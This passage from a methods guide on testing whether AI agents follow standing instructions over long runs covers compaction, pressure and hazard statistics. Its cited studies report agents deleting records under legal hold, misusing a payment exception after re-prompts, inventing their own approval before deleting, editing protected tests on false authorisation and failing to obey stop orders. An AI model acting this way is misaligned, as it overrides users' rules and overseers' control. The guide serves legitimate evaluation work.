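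To estimate the total effect of compaction, the tester should leave out both the presence of the rule and the number of tokens in the context, because compaction can change the risk by removing the rule or by shortening the context. A second regression that includes both can suggest how much of the effect comes from lost rules. That result needs more caution, because a rule that the user and agent have discussed several times may be more likely both to stay in a summary and to be followed, so its presence alone may not explain the lower risk.

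### Randomising the trigger and branching runs

A tester can separate the effect of compaction from the effect of run length by randomly choosing, before each run starts, the token count that triggers compaction, for example 100,000, 200,000 or 400,000. Claude Code has a setting for this trigger, and automatic compaction in Anthropic's API accepts any trigger from 50,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's developer guide. The analysis should compare runs by the trigger they were assigned, including runs that finished before reaching it. Grouping runs by whether they compacted would bring back the original bias. Salle and colleagues varied the trigger similarly, but compared task scores rather than the timing of violations.

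Branching gives a more direct comparison. The tester pauses a clean run, saves its history and the state of its files and tools, and continues copies of it under different conditions, so the runs are identical up to the branch. Anthropic's API can produce a summary on request, so the tester can continue one copy from the summary and another from the full history.

Restating the rule in half of the copies separates the effect of losing the rule from the other effects of compaction. The table shows hypothetical violation rates over the next 100 steps.

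| | Rule not restated | Rule restated |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 6% | 3% |
| Summary | 18% | 4% |

In this example, compaction triples the risk from 6% to 18%. With the rule restated in both branches, the difference is only 1 percentage point, so most of the harm comes from losing the rule. The inbox experiment had only the two summary conditions, so it could measure the benefit of the reminder but not the full effect of compaction.

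Testers need fewer runs if they compare paired copies of the same run. Suppose a tester saves 100 clean runs and continues each one once with its full history and once with a summary, without restating the rule. The agent breaks the rule in both copies of 4 runs, only in the compacted copy of 14, and only in the uncompacted copy of 2. It therefore breaks the rule in 18% of compacted copies and 6% of uncompacted copies, as in the table. McNemar's test, which compares the 14 with the 2, gives a p-value of 0.004. If the tester continues each run several times, the bootstrap should resample the original runs with all their copies, because the copies share a history.

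Several details can spoil the comparison:

- The branch point has to be well below the model's limit, or the uncompacted copy will soon run out of space. With a window of 1 million tokens, branching at 200,000 leaves plenty of room.
- One summary per saved run isn't enough to tell how reliably the summariser keeps the rule. The same history can produce a summary with the rule on one attempt and without it on the next.
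- The copies need similar opportunities to break the rule. If the compacted agent forgets to clean up, for example, it may delete fewer files and appear more obedient.

The result applies to runs that are still clean at the branch point. The tester should branch at several points to cover different stages of the work.

### Putting the rule back

A harness can keep a rule out of the summary process and insert its exact wording after every compaction. Chen calls this pinning. It lowered violations from 30% to zero across the seven models and added about 47 tokens each time. In a separate test, agents with the pinned rule still completed 99% of the permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the uncompacted history.

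Chen's harness was given the rules to pin. When rules are scattered through a conversation, the harness has to find them first. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and add any standing rule to a list. The list contained 90–95% of the test rules. In the chat setting it contained 90%, while explicitly asking the summariser to preserve the user's rules raised retention only from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3. The procedure they describe avoids duplicates but has no step for removing a rule that the user withdraws, so a harness would need to add that step.

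Zerhoudi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini identified every safety rule phrased as a command but only 62% of those phrased as facts, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". When asked whether some action would become unsafe without the sentence, the model identified 90% of the rules phrased as facts. Their full method kept 96% of rules over five rounds of compression, but that figure partly reflects the scoring, because the same classifier decided which lines to protect and which lines counted as rules.

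A restored rule can even work better than one in a long, uncompacted history. Wang and colleagues tested this with six rules whose violations are visible in an agent's replies or tool calls.

| What the model received | Responses that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Full history, no rule | 28% |
| Full history, rule in the first user message | 73% |
| Summary of that history | 32% |
| Summary, with the rule placed after it | 99.7% |

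Compaction removed nearly all of the rule's effect, and placing the rule after the summary more than restored it. Wang and colleagues didn't test a full history with the rule repeated at the end, so the improvement over 73% could come from the shorter context, the rule's position just before the request, or both.

These near-perfect results come from Chen and the six-rule test, which scored a single response. An inbox offers hundreds of opportunities to delete, which may explain why 13 of 100 sessions in the inbox experiment had a deletion even after a reminder. In one of those sessions, the agent wrote its own statement resembling approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the deletion tool. Chen's larger set of 270 runs with pinning had no violations, but that is compatible with a risk of up to 1.4% per request. Ten independent requests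 at that risk would give a 13% chance of at least one violation. An agent can still break a rule that the harness has put back, so a test of pinning should give it as many opportunities to do so as it will have in real use.

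## Recording pressure to break the rule

Suppose an agent is tidying a shared drive under the rule "ask before you delete anything". For 150 steps it renames and moves files, which needs no permission. By step 160 the only job left is to empty a full folder, and the user isn't answering. If the agent then deletes the files, it breaks the rule late in the run and in a long context, but the cause may be that the rule blocks the only remaining job, rather than the length of the run. The agent might have done the same if the full folder had come up at step 5.

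*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes three sources of pressure to break a rule: scarce resources, obstacles such as a tool that keeps failing, and users who stress urgency. In a follow-up, *Agentic Pressure* (Jiang, Luo and Tang, 2026), pressure depends on the ratio of the work still needed to the agent's remaining capacity. This ratio need not rise as a run nears its limit, because the remaining work shrinks too, although the paper concludes that pressure must rise sharply near the limit even without obstacles. An agent with 80 steps of work and a budget of 100 starts with a ratio of 0.8. After 50 successful steps, the ratio is 30 / 50, or 0.6. If 30 of those 50 steps fail, it is 60 / 50, or 1.2, and the agent can no longer finish within its budget. These two runs look the same in a log that records only the step number.

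### Instructions to keep going

Many harnesses tell agents to keep working until the task is complete, because this improves results on long tasks. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, tested what such instructions do when an agent can't complete the task without breaking a documented rule. In one of their three tasks, the agent was asked to bring a store of records under its size limit, which it could do only by deleting records under a legal hold. Completing the other two meant releasing software without the required approval, or sending a partner customer data that a privacy policy didn't allow the agent to share. The agent could always comply with the rule by stopping and reporting the problem.

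The persistence condition added an instruction to see the task through, and up to six messages telling the agent to continue when it tried to stop. Four further conditions kept these instructions and added a scripted user who replied at each checkpoint. The table shows the share of runs with a violation.

| Condition | Three open-weight models | GPT-5.6 Luna | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user, no added persistence | 38.9% | 0% | 29.2% |
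| No user, persistence | 68.8% | 27.1% | 58.3% |
| Persistence, silent user | 47.2% | 16.7% | 39.6% |
| Persistence, user who says "Okay, continue." | 48.6% | 6.2% | 38.0% |
| Persistence, user who says they trust the agent | 65.3% | 6.2% | 50.5% |
| Persistence, user who asks the agent to justify its last action | 41.7% | 2.1% | 31.8% |

With the questioning user, violations fell back almost to the level without added persistence, but most of that drop may not be due to the questions. Even in the "silent user" condition, the agent received the message "(No user response.)" at each checkpoint, and the harness held its first change to a file or database for sign-off. With those additions alone, violations fell from 58.3% to 39.6%. The questioning user lowered the rate further to 31.8%, but that is a difference of 15 runs out of 192, and a simple test doesn't rule out chance. The evidence that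 a questioning user is safer than a trusting one is stronger, with violations in 61 runs for the questioning user and 97 for the trusting one.

These rates come from only three tasks. They also understate the effect of persistence, because the harness's default prompt already included an instruction to keep working.

### Unfinished-Bench with and without persistence

Lee and colleagues used a similar persistence condition in Unfinished-Bench, their larger test of office work with 97 scenarios. Each scenario has a version with the rule in an internal document and another in which the user states the same rule in the request. Twelve open models did each task once with persistence and once without. The harness sent up to six re-prompts, each marked as an automated notice so that the agent wouldn't mistake it for permission from the user.

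| Source of the rule | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The second row is closer to a standing instruction, so 43.6% would be a poor forecast for standing instructions. But persistence had at least as large a relative effect on rules from the user, nearly doubling the odds of a violation. The rates are also averages across models that varied widely. With persistence and a rule in a document, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b broke it in 89.7%.

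In one run, a research grant payment needed two signatures and had only one. The agent, running on Gemma 4 12B, tried to sign in an authorised person's name, but the tool rejected the attempt. The agent then stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the second re-prompt, it made the payment using an exception meant for payments that a bank had returned. When the user stated the rule, the same model kept refusing to pay through all six re-prompts.

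Persistence also made runs longer, raising the median number of tool calls from 22 to 41. If a tester pooled both conditions without recording persistence, longer runs would seem riskier even if length itself had no effect.

The timing of the violations suggests that extra length doesn't fully explain them. In 439 pairs of runs, the agent broke the rule only in the run with persistence, and in half of these pairs it did so before any re-prompt arrived. Some of the 439 must be due to chance, because the published rates imply that in about 83 pairs the agent broke the rule only in the run without persistence.

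In a separate test, the harness sent only the automated marker, with no instruction to continue. Violations differed significantly from the runs without persistence in only one of 24 comparisons, so having another turn was not enough to explain the effect of the re-prompts.

### Harder cases and longer runs

The tasks in both of these studies had no permitted way to finish, but every case in *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) had one. The agents helped simulated patients get care by dealing with insurers, clinics and suppliers, and had to follow rules such as getting the patient's consent before sharing records. Fourteen models each attempted 47 cases three times.

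In 921 of the 1,974 runs, the agent achieved everything the case required, but in 254 of those (28%) it also broke a rule. The share was 11% in light cases, 24% in standard cases and 45% in hard ones. Part of this increase may come from extra opportunities to break a rule, since the difficulty score counts the permissions an agent has to obtain. But if each opportunity carried the same independent risk, a hard case would need about five times as many opportunities as a light one to explain the whole increase.

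Among runs that achieved everything, those with a violation averaged 80 steps and those without averaged 56. When Vasudevan and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same case, the difference was only 6 steps, so most of the apparent link between run length and rule-breaking came from differences between cases and models.

Violations didn't cluster at the end of runs either. In runs where an agent acted without permission, it first did so a median of 42% of the way through, and in 35% of these runs it did so within the first third. After every action, the software also rebuilt a file of the facts and permissions found so far and put it in the system prompt, so agents had little need to remember them.

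One patient agreed to let the agent contact his primary care office about a mobility scooter. The agent later booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic and gave the clinic his details, citing his consent to contact the primary care office. It could have asked for his consent again. Testers should therefore record separately whether a permitted way to do the task exists and whether the agent has found it.

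### Drift inherited from another agent

An agent's history can itself contain pressure to break the rule. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated investment fund for 30 steps. The system prompt told them to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to protect the environment. All the newer models kept to the goal, with minor fluctuations, but the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from it.

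The researchers then gave the newer models a 30-step history in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to maximising profit. These models had faced the same kind of pressure for 30 steps without drifting, so the drift depended on what the history contained, not only on its length.

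The effect of a longer history is less clear. Agents had to reduce emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then switch to pursuing profit, and most drifted more when the first phase was longer. But when models took over a 32-step history from GPT-4o-mini, many invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old environmental stocks. A longer first phase may leave more of these stocks to sell, which would make the switch harder for reasons other than context length.

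The results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, most of the models recovered after inheriting a history that contained drift. Although both settings tested pursuit of a goal rather than obedience to a rule, the results suggest that when one agent takes over from another, the log should record any violations in the inherited history.

### Coding pressure at each step

A tester can add pressure to the regression as a set of covariates, with a value for each opportunity to break the rule.

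| Covariate | How to code it |
|---|---|
| Rule blocks the task | 1 if the agent can't do the next required piece of work within the rule, for example because it needs permission and nobody answers |
| Failed attempts | Number of errors and rejected actions since the agent last made progress on that piece of work |
| User pushing | 1 if the user or the harness has urged the agent to finish since its last attempt, with the type of push in a separate field |
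| User silent | 1 if the agent has asked a question and has no answer |
| Earlier violations in context | Number that the agent can see, including those by other agents |

As with compaction, each value must describe the situation before the agent acts. A program can count failed attempts and unanswered questions. A person who judges whether the rule blocks the task shouldn't see the step number or what the agent did next, because knowing that the agent broke the rule makes the person more likely to see a conflict. The agent's statement that it had no choice is poor evidence, since it may be justifying the violation.

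The type of pressure matters because models respond to some types much more than others. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing chatbots that had to choose certified suppliers. In one setting, with a neutrally worded rule and a small fine, compliance was 9% or lower in every model when the user cited a deadline. Some of the models rarely complied in that setting even without pressure, so the deadline can't explain all of those low figures. The comparison is clearer for GPT-OSS-120B, which complied in at least 84% of trials without pressure, 67% when the user openly overrode the rule, and 9% under a deadline. A neutral request to double-check often led models to correct a violation. The chats lasted only one or two turns, so the results help with choosing which types of pressure to record but don't show how pressure builds up over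 a long run.

Testers should also record claims of permission under a separate code. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash coding tasks that they couldn't complete without editing a protected test. Without further pressure, the models made no forbidden edits in 46 runs. When a message falsely claimed that someone had authorised the edit, they made it in 3 of 52 runs. The sample covers only seven tasks, but the results suggest that some current models usually follow a rule even when it conflicts with their task. Testers should therefore estimate the effect of such a conflict for each model instead of assuming that it is large.

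The regression then becomes

logit h(t) = α(t) + β₁ × blocked(t) + β₂ × failures(t) + β₃ × pushing(t) + β₄ × silent(t) + task

As before, h(t) is the hazard per opportunity. A tester can add earlier violations in context in the same way.

### When the length effect disappears

The table shows hypothetical results for 2,000 deletions in runs with no earlier violation. "Conflict" means the agent has to delete something to finish the task and nobody answers its request for permission.

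| | No conflict | Conflict | All deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the run | 9 of 900 (1%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |
| Second half of the run | 4 of 400 (1%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 64 of 1,000 (6.4%) |

In the last column, the hazard appears to more than triple from the first half of the run to the second, with an odds ratio of 3.5. In each of the other columns, the hazard is the same in both halves, so the odds ratio falls to 1 once the regression includes conflict. The second half looks riskier only because 60% of its deletions involve a conflict, compared with 10% in the first half.

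The remedy is also different. Having someone answer this agent's requests would help, but shorter sessions wouldn't if the same conflicts came up in them.

If the hazard under conflict had instead risen from 10% in the first half to 20% in the second, length or something related to it would still matter. Adding an interaction between conflict and step number to the regression would let it detect an increase that occurs only under pressure.

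A long context may cause failed attempts, so including them in the model can hide part of the effect of length, just as including the missing rule hid the effect of compaction. It is worth fitting the model with and without them.

### Placing the same conflict early and late

Ordinary logs may contain so few early conflicts that the estimate for that group is too uncertain to use. An experiment can create more.

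Randomising the order of requests keeps the later ones from being harder on average, but it doesn't equalise the pressure to break the rule. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 requests in random order. In some runs, comments in the code argued against a rule in AGENTS.md. In one test with these comments, GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose to 100% by the ninth request. Without the comments, violations were mostly rare, although in one test they also rose over time in two of the three models. The agents kept encountering new comments as they worked, so they had seen more arguments against the rule by the time they reached the later requests.

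*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) cut recorded runs at ten sampled positions, inserted the same order to stop at each, and recorded how seven models responded. On one set of coding tasks, failures to stop rose from 0.3% near the start to 1.2% near the end. On another, they peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. They showed no clear trend in recorded sessions with real developers. Towards the end of runs in the first set, models more often gave as a reason that the work was nearly finished. Tests therefore need to vary the position of a conflict separately from the amount of work left.

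For the deletion rule, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Write one conflict, such as a full folder that the agent must empty while the user doesn't answer.
2. Randomly place it after about 10 steps or about 150, with the same wording and the same number of failed attempts before it.
3. Add a version at each position in which the user answers promptly, so that the rule doesn't block the task.
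4. Leave the same amount of work after the deletion in all four groups.
5. Include no other deletions, as in the experiment on turns and tokens.

If agents break the rule in 10% of early conflicts and 20% of late ones, about 200 independent runs at each position would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using recorded histories for the late runs saves compute, but the histories should contain no violations.

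A larger experiment can vary several kinds of pressure at once. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, independently randomized 12 features of their scenarios and estimated the features' effects with logistic regression on more than 600,000 responses. A conflict between the model's goal and what people wanted had one of the largest effects, while irrelevant filler text did not. The researchers measured actions such as suppressing a message, not violations of a standing instruction.

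Järviniemi and colleagues also warn against adjusting a scenario until the model misbehaves and then removing one feature to measure its effect. The misbehavior rate will tend to fall whichever feature the tester removes, because luck partly explains why it was high in the chosen scenario. Similarly, if a tester adjusts a conflict that comes late in the run until agents break the rule, and then moves it to the start, the early version will look safer than it is. The tester should settle the wording using a mix of early and late runs, and then collect new runs for the comparison.

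## Telling rising risk from differences between runs

A regression can adjust only for differences that the log records, but two runs of the same task can also differ in unrecorded ways. For example, the agent may have misread the rule at the start of one run. Statisticians call an unrecorded difference frailty when it makes some runs more prone to violations than others. Frailty can make the hazard appear to fall when the risk in every run is constant, and it can hide a real rise.

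### How constant risks produce a falling hazard

Suppose a tester starts 1,000 runs. Half are frail, with a constant hazard of 10% per step, and half are sturdy, with a constant hazard of 0.1% per step.

| Step | Frail runs still clean | Sturdy runs still clean | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 5.05% |
| 11 | 174 | 495 | 2.7% |
| 21 | 61 | 490 | 1.2% |
| 31 | 21 | 485 | 0.5% |

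The average hazard falls by 90%, even though no individual run becomes less likely to break the rule. Most frail runs break the rule early and leave the risk set, so most of the remaining runs are sturdy. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes this effect in groups of people, animals and machines.

The falling hazard is still useful for forecasting. A run that is clean after 30 steps has a 96% chance of being sturdy, so an operator can reasonably worry less about it. But the falling hazard doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work. An operator who thought it did might give the agent 30 harmless steps before its first deletion, which wouldn't help because harmless steps don't reveal which runs are frail.

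The effect of splitting a job into several sessions depends on whether the frailty comes from the session or the task. In this example, 44% of 120-step runs stay clean. If the agent misreads the rule in half of all sessions, splitting the job into four fresh sessions of 30 steps would leave only about 7% of jobs clean, because each session is another chance to misread it. If half of the tasks are frail instead, splitting the job makes no difference, because a frail task stays frail in every session.

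The average risk can stay level even when the risk in each run is rising. Suppose the frail runs have hazards of 40%, 50% and 60% in three successive blocks of steps, and the sturdy runs have 4%, 5% and 6%. Of the 1,000 runs, 220 break the rule in the first block (22%), 174 of the remaining 780 do so in the second (22%), and 117 of the remaining 606 in the third (19%). The risk in every run rises by half from the first block to the third, while the average stays level and then falls. Vaupel and Yashin write in *The Deviant Dynamics* that death rates rise faster for individuals than for the group as a whole.

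If each run has a constant hazard, frailty alone can only make the average hazard among clean runs fall or stay level. A rise is therefore better evidence than a fall that the hazard changes within runs, unless the mix of runs changes for another reason. For instance, if runs with a low hazard finish their tasks sooner, runs with a high hazard make up a growing share of the rest and the average goes up.

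Repeated attempts at coding tasks show how strong this selection can be. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) used four recorded runs of the OpenHands coding agent on each of 500 tasks to calculate what would happen if it retried after each failure. The first attempt succeeded on 59.7% of tasks. Huang's completion figures imply that the second attempt succeeded on 16% of the tasks that reached it, the third on 7% and the fourth on 5%. Success rates fell because only the harder tasks were left for later attempts. The agent did not get worse, since Huang averaged over every possible order of the same runs.

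### A dispute about half-lives

Researchers have argued over the same problem in data on whether agents complete their tasks, rather than whether they follow rules. The data come from METR, a research organisation that measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half of the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. The agent's time horizon is then a half-life. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. We would expect this pattern if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failing any of them meant failing the whole task. The constant-hazard curve fitted METR's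 data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter.

Gus Hamilton then fitted Weibull curves to the data. The shape parameter k was below 1 for every model, which suggests that the hazard falls as the task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted this and gave up his earlier hypothesis. He estimated k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans.

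The choice of curve affects forecasts considerably. For an agent with a one-hour time horizon, a k of 0.6 predicts success on 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 6% under a constant hazard. On 15-minute tasks, it predicts 74% instead of 84%.

But Ord had already noted another explanation in a footnote to his first paper. Some tasks may be harder per minute than others, and averaging across all of them would make the hazard appear to decline even if it were constant within each task.

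### Why the time-horizon curve can't settle it

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the time-horizon curve can't distinguish between these explanations. The argument has three steps:

1. Each task in METR's data has only one length. A four-hour task is not a ten-minute task continued for longer, so the data never show the same task at two lengths.
2. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task but differs between tasks. Most successes on long tasks then come from tasks with a low hazard, so the success curve levels off and a Weibull fit gives a k below 1. In a simulation of this kind, Zhao got a fitted k of 0.53, although the true value within every task was 1.
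3. Tasks with rising hazards can produce the same curve if they differ from each other even more. A fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with any k of 0.6 or higher within tasks, so the hazard could be falling, constant or rising.

Hamilton's fits therefore set a lower limit on k within tasks but no upper limit. Running more tasks once each would make the curve more precise but would not remove the ambiguity.

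### The test with repeated runs

Running each task more than once provides the missing information. Let H(t) be the total hazard that builds up over a typical task of length t, and let Z be a task's frailty, which multiplies that total. The probabilities for one task are

one run succeeds: exp(−Z × H(t))

two runs both succeed: exp(−2 × Z × H(t))

Two successes on a task of length t are therefore as likely as one success on a task with twice the total hazard. If the hazard is constant, that second task is twice as long. If the total hazard grows in proportion to t^k, it is 2^(1/k) times as long.

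| Hazard within a task | k | Two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a task of |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.5 | 4 hours |
| Constant | 1 | 2 hours |
| Rising | 2 | 1.4 hours |

When task length is plotted on a log scale, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted by 1/k doublings. Suppose an agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The hazard is constant if two runs both succeed on 41% of the one-hour tasks, and rising if they both succeed on more.

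The test works because agreement between runs shows how much tasks differ, and large differences between tasks can hide a rise in risk. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined sets of repeated runs by one AI on one task in METR's data. They found that all runs had the same outcome in 83% of these sets. They would have expected about 60% if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the AI and the task's length.

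Zhao applied the test to two public releases of METR's data. No model's 95% interval for 1/k was entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses, so there was no clear evidence of a falling hazard. The evidence for a rising hazard is mixed. The table shows how many of the stronger models (time horizons of at least 100 minutes) had an interval entirely below 1.

| Runs or tasks compared | Earlier release | Later release |
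|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, but only tasks on which METR timed people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

For GPT-5 in the earlier release, the estimate from different batches was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. That corresponds to a k of about 3, a steep rise. In the later release, the result disappears when Zhao leaves out the tasks whose human times METR only estimated.

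The test also depends on several assumptions:

- Runs of the same task must be independent of each other. If an outage affects a whole batch, its runs will agree more often and the hazard will seem to rise. Comparing runs from different batches removes only this kind of dependence.
- Short and long tasks must have the same spread of frailty.
- The number of runs per task must not depend on how hard the task is, for example because testers reran the tasks that failed.
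- The single-run curve must have the shape that METR fits.
- A long task must behave like a short one continued. Otherwise, a k above 1 may only mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human time.

METR's data can't confirm these assumptions. Testing the last one would require the same task at several lengths, as Zhao points out. The safest conclusion is that the time-horizon curve does not show that the hazard falls, and that the evidence for a rise is suggestive at best.

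These values of k shouldn't be applied to standing instructions, because an agent can fail its task while following every rule, or complete it by breaking one. Testers of standing instructions also have the advantage of logs that record the step of each violation, so they can use a 300-step run to see what happened in its first 50 steps. But differences between runs can still distort the hazard.

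### Designs for studies of standing instructions

The simplest improvement is to run the same task with the same rule many times. Differences between tasks then can't bend that task's survival curve, although differences between its runs can still affect it.

If the test takes place in a sandbox, the tester can also let each run continue after its first violation and calculate the violation rate at each step among all runs, not just the clean ones. In the example with frail and sturdy runs, this rate is 5.05% at every step, while the hazard falls to 0.5%. Frailty pulls the hazard down, but the rate among all runs can go up because one violation leads to another. If both rise, a real increase in risk is much more likely.

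A tester should also run the same task at several lengths. An agent could tidy 10, 20 or 40 folders, with the longer versions starting with the same ten. If the hazard over those ten folders is the same in every version, a short test is a fair guide to the start of a long job. If it differs, the agent may be adjusting how it works to the length of the job.

To measure the effect of length itself, the tester can add filler before the first opportunity to break the rule. Each run gets a random amount of harmless work, such as 0, 50 or 150 steps of reading and renaming files, followed by the same deletion. No run can break the deletion rule during the filler, so no frail runs drop out. In the example with frail and sturdy runs, about 5% would break the rule at the first deletion regardless of the amount of filler. As with branching at compaction, the groups differ only in what the tester changed,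 so if the rate is higher after 150 steps, the extra work caused the increase.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, shows why early and late opportunities for error have to be alike. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, kept a ledger for 400 steps under rules given once at the start. One rule was to flag any code that had appeared before. Across 20 runs, the hazard of a first error under this rule rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. But some codes reappeared after 150 or 300 steps, which could happen only late in the run. For codes that reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. Part of the rise therefore came from harder cases, and the rest came from false alarms, which rose from 1 among 3,860 new codes to 39 among 3,740.

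When Serval added a block of irrelevant text before each step, the model lost count of its records in all 20 runs, but in none of the runs without it. The filler had no detectable effect on the model's sums, so a tester can't assume that filler affects every rule equally. Even repeating the rules can do harm. When Serval put them before every step, the model made an error with repeated codes within 25 steps in all eight runs.

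Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes. Models kept a running sum, and the researchers edited the models' previous answers so that a chosen share was wrong. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length had an effect of its own. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased. Earlier mistakes did not affect models that reasoned before answering. The experiment with four edited histories would similarly separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier violations.

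### Random effects for run, task and rule

The discrete-time regression can estimate how much runs, tasks and rules differ by including a random effect for each:

logit h(t) = α(t) + βx + u(run) + u(task) + u(rule)

Each u is a shift in the log odds shared by all rows from the same run, task or rule. Analysts usually assume that the shifts follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and estimate its standard deviation. If the standard deviation for tasks is 1, the odds of a violation are 2.7 times as high for a task one standard deviation above average as for an average task.

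Each term needs its own kind of repetition. Repeated runs of the same task show how much tasks differ, and a test needs perhaps ten or more rules to show how much rules differ. With only two or three rules, it is better to give each rule its own constant.

The term for runs is the hardest to estimate. If the data stop at each run's first violation, a steep rise in α(t) with large differences between runs can fit about as well as a constant hazard with small differences. The time-horizon curve has the same ambiguity, and the estimate depends on the assumed bell curve. Data from after the first violation help distinguish the two, as long as one violation doesn't make the next more likely.

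If the effect of x differs between tasks, a regression with a single β will also report it with too much confidence.

### Effective sample size

Twenty deletions in one run are weaker evidence than one deletion in each of twenty runs. If the agent misread the rule at the start, it may get all twenty wrong for the same reason. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this overlap. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses it to compare tasks, where it is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between them. The same measure works for runs. With N observations in groups of m, the effective sample size is

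effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose a tester observes 1,000 deletions, 20 in each of 50 runs, and ρ, the correlation between outcomes in the same run, is 0.3. The effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 149. If the agent broke the rule in 10% of deletions, treating the deletions as independent gives a 95% interval of about 8–12%. Using the effective sample size widens the interval to about 5–15%. Adding more deletions to the same 50 runs cannot raise the effective sample size above 50 / 0.3, or about 167.

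A regression on first violations largely avoids this problem within runs, but runs of the same task still overlap. The tester can estimate ρ for tasks from pairs of runs:

ρ = (share of pairs in which both runs have a violation − p²) / (p × (1 − p))

Here, p is the share of runs with a violation. If p is 20% and 8% of pairs have a violation in both runs, ρ is (0.08 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.25. The table shows how many independent runs would then estimate the average risk as precisely as 1,000 of these runs.

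| Tasks | Runs per task | Effective number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 75 |
| 100 | 10 | 308 |
| 500 | 2 | 800 |

But two runs per task are too few to plot a survival curve for any single task, so a study could run most tasks twice and a few of them 50 times.

Overlap between steps also affects forecasts for long runs. In the frail and sturdy example, the average risk at the first step is 5.05%. If each of 30 steps carried that risk independently, 21% of runs would stay clean, but 51% do because the violations are concentrated in the frail runs. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues instead that positively correlated errors make failure on long tasks exponentially more likely than independent errors would. This can't be true if the average error rate per step stays the same, because the chance of at least one error in T steps is never more than T times that rate. If success falls faster than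 independent errors would predict, a more likely explanation is that longer tasks have a higher error rate per step.

### McMillan's first omissions

In McMillan's Claude Code sessions, the median first omission came at the fourth function, which might suggest that agents often failed to adopt the rule at the start. His figures allow a rough estimate of the hazard in the three longer tasks. The 690 sessions contained 11,138 functions, and agents omitted the comment from about 4,200 of them. About 675 of these were first omissions and about 3,525 were later ones. Agents omitted the comment from 45% of the functions they wrote after a first omission, so they must have written about 7,800 such functions. The other 3,300 or so came up to and including the first omission, which gives a hazard of 675 / 3,300, or about 20% per function.

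With a constant hazard of 20% per function, the median first omission would come at the fourth function, and about 3% of 16-function sessions would have no omission, close to the 2% or less in the data. The early median is therefore not evidence that the agent failed to take up the rule or that its compliance declined.

But the hazard could have changed within sessions even if the average stayed constant. Compliance was 45% in the sidebar task and more than 70% in the other two, so the sessions that went longest without an omission probably came mostly from the easier tasks. That could hide a rise within each task. The increase from 20% before the first omission to 45% afterwards also has several possible explanations. Some sessions may have been more prone to omissions from the start, the rule may have lost influence over time, or the agent may have copied its own omissions.

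One check would be to compare compliance rates across sessions of the same task after each session's first omission. Sessions had about 12 functions left on average at that point. If every session had the same 55% chance of complying at each remaining function, these rates would have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. A much wider spread, with some sessions near 0% and others near 100%, would point to frailty.

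McMillan's main regression has random effects for session and task, so lasting differences in overall compliance between sessions or tasks can't explain the 5.6% fall in the odds of compliance per function. But the regression assumes that the odds change at the same rate in every task, and it estimates that rate with a 95% interval of 4.9–6.3%. Across the three longer tasks, the rate ranged from no decline to a 17% fall per function. If these three tasks are treated as a sample from a wider range of coding tasks, the interval for the average rate runs from a 27% fall to an 18% rise. More sessions of the same three tasks would hardly narrow this interval, because the uncertainty comes from having only three tasks.

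## Deciding which rules need a deterministic control

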